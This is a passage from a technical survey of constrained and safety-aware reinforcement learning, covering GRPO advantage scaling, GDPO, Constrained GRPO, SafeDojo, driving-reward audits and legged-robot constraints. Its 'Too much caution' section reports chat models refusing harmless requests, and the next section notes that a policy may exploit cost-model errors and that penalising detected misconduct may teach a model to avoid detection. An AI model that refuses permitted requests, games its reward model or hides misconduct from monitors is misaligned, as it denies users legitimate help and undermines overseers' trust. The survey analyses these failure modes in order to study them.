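GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

The simplest way to include safety is to compute r − λc for each answer and put the result into this formula. Take λ = 1 and four answers, where r is 1 for success and c is 1 for a violation:

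| Answer | r | c | r − c | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Unsafe success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe failure | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |

Training can't tell the middle two apart, although one did harm and the other merely failed.

Scaling reward and cost separately, each by its own mean and spread, before subtracting doesn't break the tie here. Both signals split evenly, so each becomes +1 or −1, and the middle answers tie at 0 again. The tie comes from setting λ to 1, which makes a violation count exactly as much as a failure. With λ = 2, the four answers have different advantages whether the scaling is done before or after the subtraction.

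Separate scaling does make a difference when violations are rare. Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and one of those four is unsafe. The rewards still scale to +1 for successes and −1 for failures. The cost has a mean of 1/8 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the unsafe answer has a scaled cost of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.6, and the other seven answers each have −0.38.

| Answer (λ = 1) | Combine, then scale | Scale, then combine |
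|---|---|---|
| Three safe successes | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| One unsafe success | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Four safe failures | −0.77 | −0.62 |

The unsafe success now ranks below the safe failures, even though λ hasn't changed, because the penalty for a violation equals the reward for 1.5 successes. It would have equaled the reward for exactly one success if half the answers had been unsafe, and for about two thirds of one if half had been unsafe and only one had succeeded. Separate scaling therefore changes the weight of a violation relative to a success from group to group, depending on how rare each is in that group.

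Neither order helps if every answer in the group is harmful. All the answers then have the same cost, so subtracting the mean removes it, and training gets no safety signal from that prompt.

### Separate scaling with fixed weights

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend scaling each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Their example has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer passes neither test and the other passes one, plain GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (They divide by n − 1 when computing the spread; dividing by n, as above, gives −1 and +1.) If the second answer passes both tests, plain GRPO gives the same advantages, although the lead is twice as large. Their method, GDPO, doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and +1.41.

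Liu and colleagues are also wrong to claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in another of their examples. Three answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one test and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so all the sums are 1 and plain GRPO learns nothing. GDPO's advantages are non-zero for each test alone, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. The same tie occurs in the four-answer example.

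The experiments favour GDPO, mostly by modest margins. On tool calling, where a model has to call outside software in a set format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the spread was worse, because the model never learned the format.

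Another test trained models on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.8% on the AIME competition problems, and nine in ten of its answers were too long. GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, scoring 29.4%, while GRPO scored 23.1% and left more answers over the limit. On several other maths tests with larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate. None of the tests included a safety cost.

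Liu and colleagues also found that fixed weights are a poor way to set priorities. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. The model learned to keep answers short first, whatever the weights, because that is much easier than getting them right. A gate that gives the length reward only if the answer is also correct worked better. With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

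### Multipliers inside the group

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, also scale the reward and constraint terms before combining them, but adjust each constraint's multiplier according to how often that constraint is violated. The weights on the reward and the constraints always add up to 1, so increasing the weight on one constraint leaves less for the reward and the other constraints.

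They argue that combining first distorts the multipliers. In the scaled signals, the effective weight of a cost is then

λ × (spread of the cost)/(spread of the combined signal)

The combined signal depends on every multiplier, so changing one alters the effective weight of all the others. Whether this counts as distortion depends on the units. If reward and cost are combined before scaling, a violation offsets exactly λ successes within a group, and dividing by the spread only changes the size of the update. Scaling them separately first keeps λ constant in units of spread, so the number of successes a violation offsets varies from group to group. Girgis and colleagues accept that their method doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian. The multiplier still responds to the real violation rate and can steer it towards the target, but the resulting policy may not earn the most reward possible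 at that rate.

The researchers' case for scaling first therefore depends on their experiments. In a small grid, an agent had to avoid lava and keep a battery charged, with a 1% limit on the violation rate for each constraint. When the researchers combined first, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they scaled first, the rates were close to the 1% limit and the five runs varied less.

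A harder test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from camera images. The benchmark's score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives the wrong way or runs a red light. Otherwise the score is an average of terms such as progress and comfort.

| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
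| GRPO on the benchmark's own score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, best of four fixed-weight versions | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Adaptive multipliers, combine first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adaptive multipliers, scale first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Adapting the multipliers made the largest difference on real scenes, and scaling the reward and costs before combining them helped further. Combining them before scaling gave the drivable-area constraint nearly all the weight, yet it still missed its target while progress kept rising. Even the best version missed the 99% targets on the test scenes, which are harder than most. On real scenes, it avoided causing a collision 95.7% of the time and stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time. PPO-Lagrangian, which has a critic, did better on the synthetic scenes and caused fewer collisions on both real and synthetic scenes.

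Girgis and colleagues also compared their method with GDPO on school maths problems, rewarding short answers and making correctness a constraint. With 7-billion-parameter models, correctness was 88.7% for their method, 76.8% for GDPO and 73.1% for adaptive multipliers when the signals were combined before scaling. PPO-Lagrangian reached 89.1%. GDPO's answers were half as long as those from Girgis and colleagues' method, so the two methods balanced length and correctness differently. Both scale the signals before combining them, so the gap in correctness is probably due more to the multipliers than to the order of scaling and combining.

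### When a gate helps

The two papers' results on gates seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues' gate improved maths accuracy, but training on the driving score, which is also a gate, made the model worse. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the product falling to zero after any violation.

In the maths test, a correct answer always earns its own reward, and the gate controls only a bonus for brevity. The model can therefore still learn from a group with one correct answer. In the driving test, the gate controls the entire reward. A path that clips the edge of the road scores zero, and so does one that runs a light and hits another car. If every path in a group breaks some rule, the model learns nothing from that scene. SMPO's weight avoids this by varying smoothly with cost, but it causes the sign errors described earlier.

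### A robot that practises in generated video

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains one for a robot arm that must handle objects without touching obstacles. Training takes place inside a world model, a network that generates video of what a series of movements would cause, so collisions do no damage.

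In SafeDojo, the policy proposes 16 trajectories for each situation. One network scores the generated frames for success, and another predicts the chance of contact at each step. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact predictions, with a limit of 0.2. SafeDojo cites Constrained GRPO as its inspiration and, like it, scales reward and cost separately, then subtracts the cost times an adaptive multiplier from the reward. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, uses Constrained GRPO and also scales reward and cost before combining them.

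| Method | Scaled within each group | Scaled again after combining | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | Combined signal | No | Fixed |
| GDPO | Each reward | Yes, across the whole batch | Fixed |
| Constrained GRPO | Reward and each cost | No | Adaptive, adding up to 1 |
| SafeDojo | Reward and cost | No | Adaptive on cost, 1 on reward |

All three 2026 methods therefore scale before combining. GDPO's second scaling divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between rewards.

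In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, SafeDojo completed 53.3% of episodes without a collision, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method that started from the same model. When the obstacles were elsewhere along the path, an arrangement the models hadn't trained on, the two were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On five tasks with real robot arms, SafeDojo averaged 70% safe success, the best of the methods tested, though the number of trials was modest.

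It's less clear that these results come from adapting the multiplier. On one simulated task with a starting multiplier of 0.3, safe success was 48% when the multiplier adapted and 46% when it stayed fixed. The starting value had a much larger effect than whether the multiplier adapted.

| Starting multiplier | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
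| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

*SafeDojo* attributes this to the short training, which lasts only 20 to 100 updates. With the published step size, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so if it starts at 0.6, it is still at least 0.4 after 20 updates. Over so few updates, it acts much like a fixed penalty and must be tuned like one.

### Too much caution

With a starting multiplier of 0.6, the robot completed half as many tasks as with 0.2. Its rate of safe success also fell, so it wasn't safer in any useful sense. The equivalent fault in a chat model is refusing harmless requests.

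Meta trained versions of Llama 2 with increasing amounts of safety data. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, but false refusals became more common. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data, so an average score over those prompts would have hidden the problem. They were far more common on 210 prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

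Those measurements date from 2023. GDPO, Constrained GRPO and SafeDojo report no refusal rates, since none of their tests involved a chat assistant. Scaling reward and cost separately could make refusals more likely when the cost is a continuous score. Suppose every answer to a baking question is harmless, but the cost model scores half of them at 0.010 and the other half at 0.012. Scaling turns these scores into −1 and +1, just as it would if they were 0.1 and 0.9. If the refusals happen to have the lower scores, training favours refusing as strongly as it would on a dangerous question. Combining reward and cost before scaling, with λ = 1, would leave a difference of 0.002, which is tiny compared with a full point for being helpful. A developer who scales first could treat all the costs as equal when their spread is below a set minimum.

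### Safety scores that are wrong

Every method here trains against an estimate of harm, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem on proxy rewards gives a general reason to expect problems from doing so. In Meta's tests, Llama 2's safety model caught 55% of unsafe answers at the threshold of 0.15, and 11% of the answers it flagged were safe. The tags on risky prompts were therefore important, because an unsafe answer that the safety model missed on an untagged prompt earned its full helpfulness score.

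Dai and colleagues' cost models classified answers as harmful or harmless with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. They identified the more harmful of two answers only about three quarters of the time. A policy in training will tend to favour harmful answers that the cost model underrates, the same selection effect that Gao and colleagues found with robot critics. Human labellers found only 2.5% of the final answers harmful, which suggests that this effect stayed limited. From the second round on, the researchers looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers, and they trained each round's cost model on fresh labels, so the policy never had long to exploit one model's mistakes. These experiments used only single questions, and a model has more ways to go wrong in a conversation over many turns.

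Penalising misconduct that a monitor detects carries a similar risk, since a model may learn to avoid detection instead of the misconduct.

The robot experiment shows how far a predicted cost can differ from the real one. On the task in the table above, *SafeDojo* reports an average predicted cost of 0.10, half the limit, for the version that started at 0.2. In the evaluation, that version completed the task in 74% of episodes but did so without touching an obstacle in only 58%, so more than one in five successes involved a collision. The paper acknowledges that meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't show that the robot meets the original constraint. Its contact labels record only whether contact occurred, so brushing against a cup counts the same as knocking it off the table.

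## Audits of driving rewards and tests on physical robots

The benchmarks described so far supply a reward and a cost. Engineers who build real machines have to write their own, and a mistake in either affects every method that uses them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such mistakes in rewards that researchers had written to train self-driving cars. They examined the formulas without training any agents.

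### Eight checks on 19 papers

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six came from respected venues for driving research. They picked ten for closer study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had included the full reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end an episode.

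| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rank trips differently from people? | Yes in 7 of the 9 they could test |
| Does it tolerate more crashes than people do? | Yes in 9 of 9 |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | One mild case |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
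| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

A bad result on any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while a bad result on any of the last four is only a warning. The hints in the first row include penalties for leaving the centre of the lane or changing lanes, and a bonus for overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes also penalises a car for changing lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the ten rewards in the closer study contained hints, and none of the papers that used those eight rewards discussed a guarantee like Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem.

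### How many trips pay for a crash

The second and third checks compare a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Most people would rank the crashed trip last, but it scores higher than staying parked under seven of the nine rewards. One of those seven comes from a racing video game, where crashes cause no real harm.

A reward that ranks a crash as the worst outcome still sets how many completed trips make up for one crash. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. A car that completes n trips for every crash earns 10n − 100, so driving earns more than parking once n exceeds 10.

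Suppose the car learns slowly, so the designer adds a small bonus for every step that it makes progress. A 5 km trip takes ten minutes, or 6,000 steps of a tenth of a second, and a car that crashes halfway has collected half the total bonus.

| Bonus per step | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Break-even trips per crash | Break-even km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 52.5 |
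| 0.001 | 16 | −97 | 6.1 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 70 | −70 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 0.04 | 250 | +20 | None: driving always beats parking | None |

The crash penalty is 100 in every row, which is 10,000 times as large as a bonus of 0.01. But the car can receive the bonus up to 6,000 times a trip and the penalty at most once, so a designer who looks only at the size of the penalty may wrongly think it is large enough. To get back to ten trips per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 730, and that would work only for ten-minute trips, since the car collects more bonus on longer ones.

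Under Ng and colleagues' theorem, the designer can keep the bonus by writing it as the change in a potential that returns to 0 when a trip ends. Without discounting, the bonuses then sum to zero over the trip, whether the car arrives or crashes, so the break-even point stays at ten.

### Crash rates in the published rewards

Several published rewards have the same fault as the invented one. In a 2018 system called CIRL, the car loses 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but every tenth of a second it earns a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. At 60 km/h, it recovers the 100 within 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route scores 16,900, even after losing another 1,000 for a second in the oncoming lane. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002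 for a total wreck, the same amount the car earns by driving 0.02 millimetres.

Two rewards rank a crash as the worst outcome. One is for a turn of about 20 metres at an intersection, where success scores 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1. Compared with waiting, success gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1, so about five successful turns offset one crash, which puts the break-even point at 0.11 km per collision. Without the small penalty for each step of waiting, breaking even would take nearly 13 turns.

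The other reward, for a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at 25 trips of 40 metres, or 1.02 km per collision. (The audit's appendix lists −515.71 for the crash, but the formula gives about −2,342, which matches the final figure.) This result depends heavily on how long the parked car waits. Knox and colleagues assume two minutes, but with four minutes the break-even point would drop to about ten trips.

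For comparison, the paper estimates how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Its lowest standard is a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose risk it puts at 37 times that of a sober one. This implies roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for the sober one. LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, breaks even at 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. Police reports leave out minor bumps that a simulator would count, so the true gap is smaller, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

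All nine rewards score arriving above crashing, and a crash ends the trip, so the car loses everything it could still have earned. The results therefore don't imply that these cars try to crash. The comparison with parking measures how high the risk of a crash can be before the reward favors staying parked over driving. It leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and relies on assumed speeds and route lengths. The gap to human drivers is large enough that most changes to those assumptions would not close it.

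If a car that drives badly is penalized heavily for each crash, it may learn never to move, so a designer might choose a mild penalty deliberately. Knox and colleagues accept the problem but suggest starting from a better policy instead, or raising a small penalty to its proper value as the driving improves. The reasoning is similar for SMPO's budget, which starts at double and then tightens.

They also suggest pricing every outcome in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip were worth $20, one death would cancel out the value of 580,000 trips. A reward with a crash penalty implies the same kind of trade without stating the price, though some people will find the explicit calculation repugnant.

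The audit is good evidence of what researchers wrote in papers up to about 2020, but it can't show what companies use in the cars they put on the road. A company that doesn't disclose its rewards may have avoided all these faults, may have worse ones, or may not train its cars with reinforcement learning at all.

### Walking robots with three rewards

Walking robots have the same problem, because a robot rewarded only for speed may drag its feet, hit the ground with its body or overload its motors. Engineers usually add a penalty for each fault and adjust the weights until the robot walks well. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) count between 6 and 14 reward terms in earlier projects and estimate that tuning often takes several months.

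Their own reward has three terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints cover the rest. Six limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, and five limit an average, such as how fast the feet slip. Each constraint adds a barrier term to the objective:

log(d − J_c)/t

In the logarithmic term, the gap d − J_c is the room left under the cost limit, and t is a constant set to 100. The slope of this term acts as a weight on cost, equal to 1/(t × gap). The weight is 0.01 when the gap is 1 and rises to 1 when the gap shrinks to 0.01. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this weight rises before the policy exceeds the limit. The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, so while a policy is over it, the algorithm sets a temporary limit just above the current cost and lowers it as the cost falls.

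Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots weighing from 11 to 135 kg. The only reward coefficient they retuned between robots was the one on torque, over a 30-fold range, though they also adjusted several constraint limits for size and shape. They then put the policies on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, which walked over stairs, slippery slopes and loose planks. Sensor data from about 25 minutes of Raibo's outdoor walking gave the following violation rates, averaged over the joints:

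| Joint constraint | Limit | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Velocity | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Torque | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

All three rates were well within the limit, so on these measures the policy transferred successfully from simulation to hardware. The hardware data don't confirm that the policy met the other eight constraints, including those on body contact and slipping feet, because the robot's sensors can't directly observe most of those quantities.

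The researchers compared the constrained design with a 12-term reward they had tuned for Raibo. In simulation, they applied both to Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy, with no retuning beyond an automatic correction for weight. With the 12-term reward, Anymal C followed commands much less accurately than Raibo had, while with constraints it did about as well as Raibo. On Raibo itself, the 12-term reward had the smaller tracking error, 0.36 against 0.50. A different formula for the tracking reward lowered the constrained version's error on Raibo to 0.37 but raised it to 0.55 on Anymal C. Constraints therefore made the transfer easier, but the results still depended on the tracking formula. The comparison took place in simulation, so it doesn't show that the 12-term reward would have done worse on hardware.

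### A tuning log

Kim and colleagues also recorded how an engineer might correct a simulated robot that bumped its body, slipped and used the wrong gait. With penalties, the engineer tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 before the bumping stopped. Fixing the slipping took four more attempts, because a weight of 10,000 stopped it but spoiled the robot's speed. Correcting the gait took two more attempts and made the slipping slightly worse. With constraints, the engineer added one limit for each fault, and all three worked the first time.

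The comparison of nine attempts with three fairly illustrates why units help. An engineer can guess that feet should slip at less than 0.1 metres per second, but has no similar basis for guessing a weight of 1,000. However, the comparison comes from a single scenario that the researchers chose, in which the engineer changes weights by factors of 10 or 100. Constraints also take some trial and error. In the main experiments, the researchers set two of the limits after looking at training logs, and the simulated robot exceeded one of its limits when they made the barrier ten times steeper.

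### Constraints as terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a cost-modulated reward for the same purpose. At each step they compute a number δ between 0 and 1 from the constraints the robot is breaking, then multiply the present reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. For one constraint,

δ = p × (size of the violation)/(largest recent violation)

The designer sets p, the highest value δ can reach, and the algorithm caps the fraction at 1. If p = 0.25 and the largest recent excess was 2, a torque 0.5 over its limit gives δ = 0.0625. The robot then keeps about 94% of its present and future reward, and after ten such steps in a row it keeps about half. It is as if each violation had some probability of ending the robot's reward, although the simulation continues.

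This weight avoids two of SMPO's problems. It can't be negative, so it never reverses the sign of a reward. An earlier violation also scales all the remaining rewards by the same factor. This doesn't change which action is best, so the robot doesn't need to observe a running total. The rewards must still be non-negative, because a violation would shrink future losses as well as future gains.

The largest recent violation is tracked as a moving average, so as the robots improve, smaller violations produce the same δ and the robots still have an incentive to reduce them. The penalty for a violation therefore depends on the robots' recent behavior, and the designer can't treat it as a measure of physical harm. When a robot breaks several constraints at once, only the largest δ applies.

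The robot, a four-legged Solo-12, had more than 60 constraint terms because each joint and foot has its own. Chane-Sane and colleagues avoided tuning 60 values of p by sorting the constraints into two groups. Body collisions and hard foot impacts got p = 1, and for the rest p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation on flat ground, over four training runs, their policy exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time and earned a reward of 683. N-P3O, a method that penalises violations in the policy update, exceeded a torque limit 8% of the time and earned 593. Ending the reward at any violation and setting p = 1 for every constraint both earned 0, because an untrained robot can hardly take a step without violating one of the 60 constraints.

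The researchers then ran their policies on the real Solo-12, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot, and a computer used a known map of the course to work out the shape of the ground around the robot. The test shows that the policies can control the physical machine, but a robot outdoors would have to sense the ground itself. The 0.5% figure comes from simulation, so it isn't comparable with Raibo's outdoor figures.

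### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later projects still separate a short reward from a list of constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) does this for Bolt, a two-legged robot, with a reward that covers only how well it follows commanded velocities. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lets engineers set different constraints for training and for use, so they can adjust a policy after training without leaving the permitted range.

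Other work penalizes the robot before it violates a limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) criticizes CaT for giving a signal only after a violation. The paper's own penalty starts at a chosen margin before the limit and grows smoothly, but stays bounded at the limit, where a logarithmic barrier would become infinite. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) raises the penalties and lowers the weight on the main task as the robot nears a limit. It also notes that nobody has yet guaranteed near-zero violations while a robot learns. Raibo and Solo-12 learned in simulation, where falls do no damage, so their success on hardware is evidence only about the finished policies.

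*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no hard-constraint violations in 5,000 simulated episodes. Like CaT, its method stops the reward after a violation but continues the episode, so the count includes any later violations. This makes the count of zero more convincing, though real lunar ground could still differ from the simulation.

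### When the cost is wrong

Constraints solve the problem of specification only if the cost measures the right thing. Advocates sometimes suggest that constraints solve it because a designer can state a limit in physical units instead of guessing a weight. But a constraint uses the same cost c as a penalty, and neither can correct c if it measures the wrong thing.

If an outdated map marks only the middle of the three steps that the delivery robot's shortcut spends in the hazard zone, the shortcut's recorded cost drops from 3 to 1. That equals the budget, so the constrained robot takes the shortcut on every trip, and its true average cost is 3. With the correct map, a fixed penalty of 0.8 sent the robot around the zone. With the outdated map, the shortcut is worth 8.15 − 0.8 × 0.90, or about 7.43, against 6.30 for the detour, so the penalized robot drives through too. A penalty above about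 2.05 or a budget of 1/3 would compensate, but the designer couldn't tell from the training data that either needs to change. If the map left out the whole zone, no penalty or budget would help.

An incomplete list of costs causes similar trouble, and Kim and colleagues' tuning log contains an example. At the start, the robot's feet slipped at 1.10 metres per second. A constraint on body contact stopped the contact, but slipping rose to 1.44 because nothing yet limited it. When the engineer replaced the constraint with a penalty of 100, body contact also fell, but slipping rose to 2.10. The lunar study likewise concludes from its ablations that designers need a constraint for every quantity they want to control.

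Some costs are formulas with weights of their own. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, train a simulated car to drive on a motorway with a constraint based on a hand-made danger score:

φ = (σ + d_min)ⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

Here d is the distance to another car, d_min is the smallest acceptable distance, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes. A positive score means danger. The designer has to choose σ, n and k, so the cost now contains the kind of weights that the constraint was supposed to remove from the reward.

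With σ = 1, d_min = 5, n = 1 and k = 1, a car 12 metres ahead that is getting closer by 10 metres per second scores 6 − 12 + 10 = 4. If the other car is in the next lane, the method leaves out closing speed along the road, and the score falls to −6. This is sensible while both cars keep to their lanes. But if the other driver is about to cut in, the score doesn't reflect the closing speed until that car changes lane. Fischer and colleagues also do not prove one of the two conditions that such a score must meet to be a valid guide to safety.

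False alarms can do more harm under a constraint than under a penalty. Suppose the delivery robot's sensor reports a violation at random on one step in 20, regardless of location. A fixed penalty of 0.8 lowers the detour's value by about 0.3, and the robot still delivers its parcels by that route. Under a constraint with a budget of zero, no policy that makes a delivery can satisfy the constraint, so the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the reward for delivering.
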